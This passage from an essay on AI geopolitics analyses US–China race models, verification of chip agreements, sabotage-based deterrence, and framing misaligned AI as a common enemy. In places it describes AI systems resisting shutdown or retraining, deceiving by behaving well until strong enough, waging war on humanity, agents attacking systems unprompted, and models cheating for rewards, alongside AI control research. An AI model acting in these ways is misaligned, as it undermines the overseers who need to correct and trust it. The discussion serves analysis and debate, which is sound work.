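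Katzke and Futerman's payoffs for an AI race illustrate how much a country's decision depends on what it stands to lose by holding back alone. They set the payoff for holding back alone at 0, which means a country should hold back if it sees more than about an 11 per cent chance that its rival will too. If that payoff falls to −10, the chance has to be above 58 per cent, and if it falls to −100, above 93 per cent. Two governments that trust each other equally could therefore reach opposite decisions if only one of them thinks that AI brings sudden dominance.

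Americans had this argument about the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the country could safely let the Soviet Union take the lead for a while. Supporters answered, "If we let the Russians get the super first, catastrophe becomes all but certain." The United States tested one first, in 1952, but this did not allow it to dominate the Soviet Union. The supporters may have been right about what a Soviet lead would have meant, but they were wrong if they thought any lead would be decisive.

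Strategists can also talk themselves into a race by leaving out an option. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about railways towards Seistan, on the border of Persia and Afghanistan. It compared the outcomes if Britain built one, if Russia built one and if both did, and concluded that Britain should build. It did not mention the possibility that neither would. An American who says that either the United States or China will build superintelligence makes the same omission, unless there is a separate reason to think an agreement would fail.

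### Checking promises about software

Many people think a moratorium on AI development would fail because software is hard to inspect. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) rejects a voluntary moratorium partly for this reason. It argues that armies want the capabilities a moratorium would forbid, and that without verification each side would assume the other was working in secret. Biological weapons are also easy to hide. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, which provided for no inspections, and then built up a huge secret weapons programme.

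In the same year, the superpowers signed a treaty limiting defences against ballistic missiles. They were still enemies, but each could check the other's launch sites by satellite. The difference suggests that rivals can keep agreements about things they can see. For AI, these are chips and data centres. In 2024, Akash Wasil and colleagues reviewed ten ways of checking AI agreements. Some need no help from the other side, while others depend on inspectors or special features in the chips.

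Hendrycks and colleagues describe several such features, mainly as a way to keep chips from terrorists and smugglers, though treaty inspectors could use them too. Timing a chip's answers to signals from known landmarks shows roughly where it is. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, so a chip whose answer arrives back within two thousandths of a second must be within 300 kilometres of the landmark. A smuggler can delay the answer but cannot speed it up. Manufacturers could also make chips that stop working unless they regularly receive a coded permission, or that connect only to an approved list of other chips, which would stop anyone from secretly assembling a large cluster. Tamper-evident cameras, which nuclear inspectors already use, could confirm that declared chips stay where they are.

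None of these methods shows what the chips are computing, and a data centre that serves a chatbot can also train a cyberweapon. An inspector who read the code could tell which it was doing but would also learn military and commercial secrets. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman see this tension as one reason arms control in general is rare, since inspections thorough enough to catch cheating may also expose a country to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI system could read everything on site and report only whether the facility complied, though they call the idea speculative. Each government would have to trust that the other had not tampered with the AI inspector, and China would hardly accept chips that needed permission from Washington to run.

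Inspections may not need to be perfect. Jervis observes that a state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does, instead of cheating first out of fear. Inspectors therefore need to detect a violation early enough for the other side to catch up, which is much easier if dangerous AI takes two years to build in secret than if it takes two months. Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms eventually to let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, which would make the inspectors' task harder.

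### Who speaks for humanity

Realists also suspect that appeals to humanity serve particular interests. The British historian E. H. Carr wrote in 1939 that powerful countries tend to present their own interests as the interests of the world. Countries that benefited from the existing order, for example, praised peace as a universal good. The German jurist Carl Schmitt, who joined the Nazi party in 1933, had argued that a state fighting in humanity's name was claiming a universal idea for itself to deny it to its enemy. He wrote that humanity as a whole could not wage war because it had no enemy, at least on this planet.

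Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, raise a related worry about efforts to protect humanity from extinction. They respond to Nathan Sears, who proposed in 2020 that governments treat humanity's survival as a security problem, much as they treat the nation's. Hobson and Corry accept that some dangers are global, but they worry that someone will have to decide what humanity needs and which emergency measures are justified, and that the decision may serve "a hegemonic set of interests posing as humanity". States have used violence in the name of humanity and civilisation before.

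They also warn against treating a risk like a threat. Emergency measures against a threat, such as an approaching army, can end when the threat does, but a risk is a condition that might lead to harm oneday, so measures against it may never end. Their example is Bostrom's "Vulnerable World Hypothesis", which they read as leading to worldwide surveillance and policing of people before they have done anything. A permanent ban on dangerous AI research might need similar measures once the research no longer required large data centres.

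*AI's greatest risk* (2025), a Tsinghua University scholar's column that the Inquirer ran from the state newspaper China Daily, argues that shared warnings about AI never led to cooperation because countries were competing to define the risk. In the scholar's account, American talk of existential risk from "frontier models" casts Silicon Valley as both the source of the danger and an essential partner in controlling it. Europe's talk of ethics and trustworthy AI suits its experience of regulation. China calls AI safety a global public good, which challenges Western dominance.

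The column is candid about everyone's interests, including China's, but it goes too far in claiming that people construct stories about risk first and find the technical threats afterwards. OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had told them to attack. People who gain from warning about a risk can still be right about it. The scholar would let countries try different ways of governing AI and see which works, which makes sense for harms a country can contain. It is a poor way to learn about loss of control, because one country's failure could leave no country able to try again.

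Carr's suspicion also applies to appeals to the national interest. Nvidia says that selling chips to China serves the United States, Anthropic says that withholding them does, and each stands to gain from the policy it recommends. A practical test of any such appeal is whether the people making it would accept the same limits themselves, and whether those bound by the limits had a say. Many AI proposals do poorly on the second point. Plan A would bind the United States and China most tightly, but it would leave most other countries as observers.

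### Restraint through threats of sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who come from both sides of the debate, argue that rivalry itself can produce restraint. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which published the 2023 statement on extinction. Schmidt led the commission that warned in 2021 that the United States was not ready for Chinese competition, and Wang was running the AI data company Scale AI when the proposal was published. Under their proposal, mutual assured AI malfunction, a state that seeks dominance through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds. Since every government can foresee this, none should think the attempt worth making.

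*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a rival's superintelligence project threatens a state either way, because the rival could lose control of it and endanger everyone, or keep control and dominate everyone else. A government therefore has reason to stop the project without deciding which danger is more likely. The paper's main concern is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems take over all AI research and design their own successors. Even if thousands of AI systems doing research sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of development would take a year.

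A rival could respond in steps:

- Espionage, such as hacking a laboratory's messages or its researchers' phones.
- Covert sabotage, in which insiders tamper with training data or hackers quietly make the training run produce a worse model.
- Open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling system or a nearby power plant.
- Physical attacks on data centres, which Hendrycks and colleagues think will probably be unnecessary.
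- Wider hostilities, including threats against targets that have nothing to do with AI.

The plan depends on three assumptions. Rivals must be able to see a dangerous project, which Hendrycks and colleagues think is easy at most companies. They must also be able to damage it. No data centre above ground can withstand hypersonic missiles, and building one underground could take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Finally, the only actors with enough chips to build such systems must be a few reasonably rational governments, so the plan also includes strict controls to keep chips and dangerous models away from terrorists and small rogue states.

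Hendrycks and colleagues say that this standoff already exists by default, but they want governments to maintain it deliberately. They propose that rivals make clear which acts would provoke which response, build up their ability to disrupt AI projects with cyberattacks so that they never need missiles, and put data centres far from cities. Rivals should also agree not to fortify the data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defences. The threat of sabotage would give each side leverage to demand inspections and the other side a reason to allow them, because a laboratory that can prove it is harmless is less likely to be attacked.

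In Jervis's terms, the threat makes being cheated less harmful, since a state that discovers a secret project can still stop it. It also largely removes the problem of relative gains, because states don't have to agree on how to divide the benefits of superintelligence while none of them is allowed to build it. But Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect the standoff to last for decades. They hope that economic growth will ease tensions until countries can develop superintelligence slowly and under joint supervision, sharing the benefits and accepting very little risk. As a benchmark, they cite the limit of three in a million that the physicist Arthur Compton set for the chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere.

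### Where the threat could fail

A threat deters only if the other side believes it. The doubts that Rendall and colleagues raise about a preventive attack by China apply to this threat too, since a cyberattack might fail and a strike on data centres would risk nuclear war.

Suppose a government sees a 20 per cent chance that a rival's project will end in its own country's destruction or subjection, and thinks that sabotage would work half the time. An attack would cut the danger by 10 percentage points. If the attack carried a 15 per cent chance of an equally disastrous war, the government would hold back. If new evidence raised the estimated danger from the project to 60 per cent, an attack would cut it by 30 points and become worthwhile. The threat of attack is therefore weakest early on, when a warning could stop the project with little loss, and strongest when there may be little time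 left to act.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum regard deterrence as promising but see dangers in it. They think it would slow AI development rather than stop it for good. Because both sides would slow each other down, it would have the opposite effect to a race. But it could lead to military escalation, and it would become dangerously unstable if AI projects could withstand cyberattacks and other sabotage, leaving missiles as the only means of attack.

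Advances in AI could bring that situation closer. A model like Anthropic's Mythos could help an attacker break into a data centre, but it could also help the owners find and fix the weaknesses first. The country with the best AI may therefore have the projects that are hardest to sabotage, just when its rivals most want to sabotage them.

Secrecy causes another difficulty. Hendrycks and colleagues want each side's readiness to attack to be common knowledge, so that nobody misreads an attack. But they also recommend covert attacks, and they note that unpredictable failures in training runs give saboteurs cover. A laboratory that cannot tell sabotage from bad luck may try again. It may also blame a rival for an ordinary fault, and its government may retaliate for an attack that never happened.

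The two sides would also have to agree on what they were deterring. Consumer AI services and a bid for superintelligence can use the same chips, and companies already use AI to help with AI research, so a state could approach full automation of that research in small steps without crossing an obvious line. To draw one, the rivals would need to agree on shared definitions, inspections and a promise not to fortify their data centres, which realists expect them to find difficult. The threat of sabotage gives governments a stronger reason to agree, but also a reason to hide their most important work from each other.

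## The case for treating misaligned AI as the common enemy

Mutual assured AI malfunction would restrain the United States and China through fear of each other. Some writers hope that fear of AI itself could restrain them instead. These writers still speak of victory, but in their proposal the rival states become allies, the enemy is AI that escapes human control, and winning means that people stay in charge.

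### A new opponent in the race

In 2023, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment wrote that officials in Washington often asked them who was winning the AI race between the United States and China. Their answer, which Transformer quotes, was "Artificial intelligence is winning, and we're nowhere near ready for what it will bring." Foreign Policy introduced their essay by suggesting that whether the United States would stay ahead might be the wrong question. AI was "winning" in a figurative sense, because it was developing faster than governments could prepare for it.

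Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute see misaligned AI as an enemy in a more literal sense. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that current training methods produce systems with goals nobody chose, and that a superintelligence with such goals would have no use for people and would defeat them, whichever country built it. They want the great powers to ban developing superintelligence by treaty and, as a last resort, to destroy data centres that break the ban.

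Rendall and colleagues make the same point in international relations terms. The world's first ruler could be a state, but a superintelligence that escaped control "might itself become the hierarch". An American who wants to beat China because they fear foreign rule therefore has a similar reason to fear AI.

Ronald Reagan offered an earlier model for this alliance. In December 1985, he told pupils at a Maryland high school about his meeting with Mikhail Gorbachev in Geneva the month before. He had told Gorbachev that their countries would "forget all the little local differences" between them if another species threatened the Earth. Gorbachev said publicly in 1987 that he would not dispute the hypothesis, but thought it was early to worry about an alien invasion. Reagan returned to the idea at the United Nations that September, and suggested that war was an alien force already among us.

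Reagan's aliens would have come from outside, and neither superpower could have hoped to control them. Carlsmith (2024), in *Gentleness and the artificial Other*, also compares AGI to aliens on their way to Earth, but notes that people get to build these ones. Any member of an alliance against misaligned AI could therefore be the one that builds it. Unlike allies facing an alien invasion, each might also hope to control the system it feared in the other's hands, and so have a reason to leave the alliance.

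### What happened at Robbers Cave

In 1954, the psychologist Muzafer Sherif and his colleagues ran the best-known experiment on reconciling hostile groups. They took 22 boys, aged about 11, to a summer camp at Robbers Cave State Park in Oklahoma. The boys came from similar white, Protestant, middle-class families and did not know each other. They were split into two groups and kept apart for about a week, while each group formed its own habits and chose a name, the Rattlers or the Eagles. The researchers then held a tournament of baseball, tug-of-war and other contests, with pocket knives as prizes. The Eagles burned the Rattlers' flag, the groups raided each other's cabins, and the staff had to stop fights.

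Shared meals and films did not help, and the boys threw food at each other during the meals. The researchers then set problems that neither group could easily solve alone. The camp's water supply failed, a film cost more than one group could pay, and a truck meant to fetch food would not start, so both groups pulled it with their tug-of-war rope. After the tournament, the Rattlers chose about 6 per cent of their friends from the other group, and the Eagles about 8 per cent. By the end of the camp, the figures were 36 and 23 per cent.

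However, Sherif was wary of common enemies. At an earlier camp, in 1949, he had united two hostile groups in a softball game against a team from outside. Their hostility fell for a while, but he thought uniting some groups against others would lead to larger conflicts in the long run. At Robbers Cave he relied on shared problems instead, although the staff blamed vandals for the water failure. The result supports the shared-risk frame more directly than it supports a war against AI, because the boys could restore the water together without defeating anyone.

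Later critics questioned how much even this showed, since the study had only 22 boys and no comparison group. The psychologist Michael Billig pointed out in 1976 that the camp contained a third group, the researchers, who could start and end the conflict. The historian Gina Perry later described a 1953 camp where the boys had made friends before Sherif's team divided them. When the staff tried to provoke a feud, the boys grew suspicious of the staff, and Sherif abandoned the experiment. Rivals may therefore refuse to unite, or to fight, if they think someone is manipulating them. Chinese officials already suspect that American warnings about AI serve American companies.

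Newer experiments have tested machines as the outsider. In 2020, Joshua Conrad Jackson, Noah Castelo and Kurt Gray published six studies with 3,312 participants. Reminding people that robots were taking over human work reduced their prejudice against other races and religions. In a simulated economy, it also led them to pay members of their own and other groups more equally. The researchers traced the effect to a stronger sense of belonging to one human group. But in the same year, Monica Gamez-Djokic and Adam Waytz found that people who worried more about automation tended to be more hostile to immigration. When machines threaten their jobs, some people may turn against other humans competing for the same work.

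Ori Weisel and Ro'i Zultan found in 2016 that players in a conflict game did more for their group when they thought an opposing group threatened all of them, but kept their money when they thought the threat was only to themselves. Warning people that AI could harm everyone might therefore work better than warning them that it could harm them personally.

A shared danger can also produce cooperation without any enemy, though not reliably. In a 2008 experiment by Manfred Milinski and colleagues, students in groups of six were given €40 each, and each group had to contribute a total of €120 to avoid a simulated climate disaster. If a group fell short, its members faced a 90 per cent chance of losing whatever they had kept. Contributing equally would have guaranteed each student €20, while a student who kept all €40 in a group that failed would end up with €4 on average. Only 5 of 10 groups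 reached the target. When the chance of disaster was 50 per cent, 1 of 10 did. The participants were students playing for small sums, but they often failed to cooperate against a danger they all understood.

### An enemy without malice or an address

Calling AI an enemy suggests that it wants to harm people, but Stephen Hawking wrote in 2015 that the real risk with AI "isn't malice but competence". He compared people to ants drowned by a dam builder who has nothing against them. This comparison also weakens the idea of a war, because the ants cannot surrender to the builder, threaten him or offer him anything. They could have saved themselves only by influencing the plans before construction began. People can still influence how AI is built, but an alliance that formed only when a misaligned superintelligence appeared would probably form too late.

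Until then, it is hard to say who the enemy is. With OpenAI's swarm, it might have been those particular agents, the model behind them, or the company that ran them. Other copies of the same model could have been doing useful work at the time. A misaligned system might also behave well until it was strong enough to stop pretending.

Defenders of the idea can reply that engineers often prepare for an adversary without knowing that one exists. In their 2023 work on "AI control", Ryan Greenblatt, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues assumed that a capable model was trying to insert hidden flaws into code, and tested safeguards that used a weaker, trusted model and limited human checking. Their method doesn't require proof that the capable model is hostile. If the safeguards hold against a model that is trying to defeat them, they should also hold against one that merely makes mistakes.

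In those tests one AI system guards against another, so the conflict is not simply between humans and machines. A reader of Carlsmith's work makes a similar point, comparing AIs to clever people, who could perhaps overpower everyone else but have no common cause. An AI planning a takeover would have to recruit others, and any of them might expose the plot. Another reader replies that this is reassuring only if many of the AIs are reliably aligned. If none are, people may lose control even if the AIs never unite. Still, a campaign against AI in general could turn people against the systems most useful for catching a dangerous one.

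### How a war with AI could start

If AI systems became adversaries, they would not have to fight us. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, asks why two sides with conflicting goals would choose violence when they could make a deal. Goldstein considers AI systems that are roughly as powerful as humans, have goals that conflict with ours and can plan around what people will do. These systems might act through a government of their own, a large company or a loose guerrilla force.

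Goldstein uses the bargaining model of war, which James Fearon developed in 1995. Two sides dispute a stock of resources worth 1. Side A would win a war with probability p, and the war would destroy a share d of the resources. On average, each side can expect:

A's value from war = p(1 − d)

B's value from war = (1 − p)(1 − d)

The two sides' expected shares from fighting add up to 1 − d, where d is the fraction war would destroy. This is less than the whole, so some peaceful division is always better for both. If each side has an even chance of winning and war would destroy 20 per cent, each can expect 0.4 from fighting. A deal that gives A anything between 0.4 and 0.6, and B the rest, makes both better off.

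Bargaining can fail if the two sides disagree about who would win. Suppose people think they have a 90 per cent chance of winning, and the AI thinks it has a 70 per cent chance. People will accept no less than 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 of the resources, and the AI no less than 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. Those demands add up to 1.28, which is more than the total of 1 available to divide.

Goldstein expects such disagreements because nobody can convert a test score into a chance of winning a war, and no such war has happened before. Each side would also have private information about its own strength that it could not simply reveal, because each side gains by bluffing, and an AI that proved it could break into a network would help people repair the network. People who believe that AIs can never be more than obedient tools would see no need to bargain.

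The second problem is that a side may be unable to commit to keeping a deal. Suppose there are 100 units of resources now and another 100 later, and that the winner of a war gets all the resources from then on, less a fifth lost to the war. People have an 80 per cent chance of winning now, so a war is worth 0.8 × 160 = 128 units to them. Later, a stronger AI would leave them only a 30 per cent chance, and it could get away with offering them just what they could expect from war, 0.3 × 80 = 24 units. Even if the AI gave them all 100 units today, they would end up with only 124. The AI could promise a larger share later, but nobody could make it keep the promise once it had become stronger. People would therefore do better by attacking now, and the AI, knowing this, might attack first.

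Some compromises would make the problem worse. Letting an AI improve itself a little strengthens it in the next round of bargaining, and giving people an off-switch weakens it. Goldstein compares such compromises to territory like the Golan Heights, where the high ground gives its holder a military advantage. Sudden jumps in capability would be especially dangerous because they would leave little time to adjust.

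A war might also be hard to limit. Human enemies often limit wars by recognising the same boundaries, such as rivers, cities and the line between soldiers and civilians. AIs may have no cities or civilians, so people would have nothing similar to spare in return, and attacking a data centre in a human city could kill many people. In Goldstein's illustrative payoffs, each side gets 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does. If only one side holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. With these payoffs, a side should hold back only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same.

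Goldstein's remedies include better measurement of AI capabilities, limits on how fast they improve, and even a physical territory for AIs, perhaps in Antarctica, so that any war would have a border. Goldstein also warns that politicians might start a war on AI to distract voters from economic trouble, and that people may treat AIs as a despised out-group. These warnings are a reason not to build a political movement around hating AI, even though Goldstein takes it seriously as a possible adversary.

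The model covers only a middle range of AI power. Goldstein accepts that it does not apply to "humans who step on ant-hills", since war does the stronger side almost no harm when the gap in power is large enough. A commenter on *Will AI and humanity go to war*, Goldstein's LessWrong summary of the paper, objected that working out how ants might negotiate with people looks like a small part of the ants' problem. If AI passes quickly from human-level power to superintelligence, bargaining may be possible only briefly.

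### Legal rights as a route to peace

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose that the law give AIs a reason to keep the peace. A company currently owns its AI and can switch it off or retrain it. A company whose AI shared 40 per cent of its goals would want to replace it with one that shared 80 per cent. The AI would have a reason to resist, and its resistance would give people a stronger reason to shut it down. Salib and Goldstein describe this as a prisoner's dilemma in which each side does best by disabling the other first, although both would be better off at peace.

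They think threatening AIs with punishment would add little, because a misaligned system already expects people to switch it off. Giving it a right not to be switched off would not solve the problem either, because people could not credibly promise to respect the right as the system grew stronger, and one side would lose whatever the other gained from it.

They would instead let AIs make contracts, own property and sue people who wrong them, as corporations can. People might give an AI computing power in exchange for a cancer treatment. No court could enforce a contract not to destroy humanity, because nobody would be left to sue, but courts could enforce billions of small exchanges. Both sides would then stand to lose future trade if they turned to violence.

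Suppose an AI has an even chance of seizing 100 units by force, while trade with people would bring it 10 units a year. An attack would gain it 50 units on average, so trade brings in more after five years. If the AI later became strong enough to have a 90 per cent chance of winning, and people could offer it only 1 unit a year, trade would take 90 years to match the average gain from attacking. Peace therefore depends on people having enough to offer the AI in trade.

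Salib and Goldstein expect this to last longer than many people think. Even an AI that was better than people at everything might pay them to do simple jobs, because its own time would be more valuable elsewhere. But the pay might not cover the cost of food, and the AI might prefer to take the land. Salib and Goldstein say rights are no panacea and catastrophic conflict could still arise in many ways.

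The plan is also hard to combine with a common-enemy campaign. Governments at war usually ban trade with the enemy, and a public that had learned to see AIs as invaders would be unlikely to let them own property.

### Seeing AIs as alien others

The economist Robin Hanson accuses people who worry about AI risk of "othering" AIs, or treating them as a hostile group because they are different. Hanson expects AIs to resemble people, since companies will design them for human jobs and laws will constrain them as laws constrain us. He adds that human values will drift with or without AI, so our descendants may be strangers to us too.

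Carlsmith, in *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, replies that some differences justify fear. If you dislike murder and your neighbour Bob enjoys it, you have good reason to keep power away from Bob. Carlsmith also thinks that Hanson infers too quickly that AIs that fit into the economy will have human-like values, and doubts that laws would still protect people if AIs held most of the power to enforce them. This doubt about enforcement also applies to Salib and Goldstein's contracts.

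But Carlsmith does not want fear to be our only attitude toward AI. The 2024 essay contrasts a diver who patiently befriended an octopus with Timothy Treadwell, who loved grizzly bears and lived among them until one ate him. Treadwell rightly saw the bears as fellow creatures but wrongly assumed they felt the same about him. Carlsmith argues that an AI, like an enemy soldier, could be both a danger and a being whose interests matter. On this view, governments could restrain a dangerous system without teaching people to hate it.

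How people describe AI may also affect how AI systems behave, because language models learn from text that includes stories about hostile machines. In a 2026 study, Cameron Tice, Puria Radmard and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on different amounts of text about AI. Adding documents about misaligned AI made the models choose misaligned actions more often, while adding documents about well-behaved AI cut the rate from 45 to 9 per cent. Later training weakened these effects but did not remove them. Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2025 that training a model on documents describing how models cheat to earn rewards could make it more likely to cheat, though further training removed the most serious behaviour.

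These experiments show that descriptions can change a model's behaviour, but the models in the 2026 study were much smaller than leading ones, and the researchers controlled how much of each kind of text the models were trained on. The results do not establish that a politician's speech about an AI enemy would make the next model dangerous. Defenders of the frame can also reply that developers can filter hostile stories out of the training data, or add more stories about AIs that behave well, while people continue to warn one another.

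### What the story may leave out

Many people who see misaligned AI as the common enemy would define victory as "solving alignment". In *Against the Manhattan project framing of AI alignment* (2025), Simon Friederich and Leonard Dung object to treating alignment as a well-defined technical task that scientists can complete, as the wartime scientists completed the bomb. They question the assumptions behind this view, which are that a system is either aligned or not, that researchers can measure which it is, and that success is realistically within reach. They fear that the view encourages society to develop and deploy AI faster than is responsible, because leaders may expect a technical solution to make everything safe.

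*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) goes further, arguing that nobody can solve alignment "once and for all", because it depends on what people want and on how AI systems behave in a changing society. The paper still treats alignment as an important way to control risk, alongside laws and institutions. Defenders of a large alignment project can accept this, since a partial solution that lowered the chance of losing control would be worth having, but they would have to give up the promise of a final victory.

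Other critics think that casting AI as the enemy draws attention away from the companies that build it. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) argues that treating superintelligence as destiny puts it above questions of democratic governance, and notes that the foundation Open Philanthropy has given $336 million to safety research focused on alignment. That is a large sum for research, but American companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres.

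Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) found support for the complaint in academic writing. They searched two databases in September 2024 and examined 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. Many described AI in human terms, as a rival or as a machine that might become conscious, while few examined the power of large technology companies or the infrastructure that AI depends on. However, they missed much of the technical research on AI safety because they left out work that had not passed peer review. The case for concern also doesn't require conscious machines. Salib and Goldstein define AGI by what it can do and say that it need not be conscious.

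Talk of an AI enemy could help a company present its failure as an attack by something beyond its control. If newspapers report that a swarm of agents attacked a computer system, readers may ask how to stop the swarm before they ask why OpenAI released it. But many people who describe AI as a potential adversary want stricter rules for its makers. The Center for AI Safety helped draft SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required safety tests and made companies liable for some harms. Bareis and colleagues criticise the bill's alarmist language and count the investor Marc Andreessen among those who helped bring fears of AI catastrophe into American policy. But according to Transformer, Andreessen's firm paid for a campaign website that opposed the bill and warned it would "let China take the lead on AI".

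## How hostility between rivals changes the risks they accept

Marc Andreessen, whose firm paid for the website opposing California's safety bill, wrote in 2023 that "the single greatest risk of AI is that China wins global AI dominance" (quoted in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum). Someone who believes this should accept some danger from the technology itself to stay ahead of China. How much they should accept depends partly on how bad they think a Chinese victory would be, and researchers have built mathematical models around that judgement.

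### A race in which caution costs speed

The best-known model comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams, which could be companies or countries, compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s builds its AI first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − s.

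The model also includes enmity, e, which measures how much a team minds losing to a rival.

| Outcome | Value to a team |
|---|---|
| It wins and its AI is safe | 1 |
| A rival wins and the rival's AI is safe | 1 − e |
| Disaster | 0 |

A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues leave out values above 1, which would describe people who prefer a disaster to a rival's victory, as in the Cold War slogan "better dead than red".

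Suppose there are two teams, and both know that the leader's capability is greater by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − D. Its AI would then work with a probability of just under s − D, so that is what overtaking is worth. If the follower stays behind, the leader's AI works with probability s, which is worth s(1 − e) to the follower. Overtaking therefore pays only if:

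s − D > s(1 − e), or s > D/e

The leader can choose a safety level of at most D/e, or 1 if D/e is larger than 1. If it chose a higher level, the follower would lower its own safety and win. This matches the paper's result.

With a lead of 0.2 and hostility (e) of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of only 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. At e = 0.5 it is 60 per cent, and at e = 0.2 it is zero. The technology and the size of the lead are the same in all three cases. The leader reduces safety because of what the follower might do, so a country that wants to win may take large risks because it believes its rival hates it. The model supports the argument that a lead makes more safety possible, but complete safety requires a lead five times as large at e = 1 as at e = 0.2.

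### What the rivals know and how many there are

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out the average danger when chance decides each team's capability, anywhere between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is large, skill matters much more than cutting corners. They compared teams that know nobody's capability, even their own, with teams that know only their own and teams that know everyone's. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

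| | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Ignorance is the safest condition in the model, because teams that don't know the race is close can't respond by taking more risks. Knowing about rivals increases the danger between bitter enemies, but it can help when enmity is lower, since a team that sees it is well ahead can be careful.

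More teams usually mean more danger. If everyone knows everyone's capability, enmity is at its maximum (e = 1), and skill and risk-taking count equally (µ = 1), the chance of disaster is 67 per cent with two teams and 83 per cent with five. Adding teams can reduce the danger when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, because only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that "friendly teams make friendly AIs" and recommend building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects.

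The race also harms the teams in it. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) gives a formula for each team's expected payoff. For two teams with e = 1 and µ = 1, it is about 0.17 each, compared with 0.5 if both took full precautions.

The warning about information depends on the assumption that the team with the highest score always wins. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) add luck to the model, so a lead only improves a state's odds, by an amount that depends on how "decisive" the race is. A performance lead of 0.2 gives a 55 per cent chance of winning when decisiveness is 1 and a 98 per cent chance when it is 20. They find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, and that public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge unless the race is highly decisive. They cite Albert Einstein,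 who said after the war that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known Germany would fail to build one.

A lead may also be less reassuring when states can choose when to deploy a technology. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states that can use a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. A state that is far behind tends to wait, as does one that is only moderately hostile. But a very hostile state that is slightly behind may cut corners, because that is its only chance of winning. The paper compares such a state to a runner who is too far back to win fairly but close enough to win by cheating. The danger can then fall if the state catches up. If the model is right, a modest American lead over a very hostile China could be more dangerous than a tie.

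They also find that making a technology somewhat safer can raise the total risk, because states respond by deploying more dangerous versions of it. In their model, the effects of most factors depend on circumstances, but enmity never reduces the danger.

### Choosing between a race and a slowdown

The following illustration uses the values from *Racing to the Precipice* with invented probabilities. A country that races has a 70 per cent chance of finishing first, and the race has a 20 per cent chance of ending in disaster. If both countries slow down together, each has an even chance of finishing first, and the chance of disaster is 5 per cent. The two choices are worth:

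Racing = 0.8 × [0.7 + 0.3(1 − e)] = 0.8 − 0.24e

Slowing down = 0.95 × [0.5 + 0.5(1 − e)] = 0.95 − 0.475e

| Enmity | Value of racing | Value of slowing down | Highest risk of disaster at which racing is still worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 16% |
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.475 | 32% |

The better choice changes from the slowdown to the race at an enmity of about 0.64. An official who puts e at 0.6 would choose the slowdown and one who puts it at 0.7 would choose the race, even if they agreed on every forecast. The last column shows how much hostility can raise the risk a country will accept. At full enmity, a country would race even if that meant nearly a one in three chance of catastrophe.

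At full enmity, a disaster is no worse in this calculation than a rival's victory. Many people who dread foreign domination would still think extinction worse, since a country can recover from domination but not from extinction. If e = 1 and a disaster is worth −1 instead of 0, racing is worth 0.36 and slowing down 0.425, so even someone who sees no value in a rival's success should prefer to slow down.

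Roussel and colleagues build this possibility into their case for a moratorium. In their model, racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if the racer wins. They replace enmity with a broader "winner's advantage", which includes hostility, how quickly AI brings military power, and how much the loser benefits from the winner's technology. They measure how bad a catastrophe would be relative to the value of a safe win, which they set at 1.

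According to the formulas, if the winner takes everything, two equally capable states that are fairly sure what it takes to build superintelligence will each keep to a joint pause only if the harm from a catastrophe would be greater than about 1.6. If the winner's advantage falls by 30 per cent, the threshold drops to about 0.8. Reducing the stakes of losing can therefore do as much for a pause as doubling the estimated harm from a catastrophe. But a state would pause while its rival kept racing only if the harm were above 8.9 when the winner takes everything, or 5.9 with the smaller advantage.

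### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

A slowdown that would benefit both countries may still fail because neither can control what the other decides. Two standard games in game theory describe this problem.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a country does better by racing no matter what its rival does. In the stag hunt, or trust dilemma, it does better by racing only if its rival races, so mutual restraint and a mutual race are both stable.

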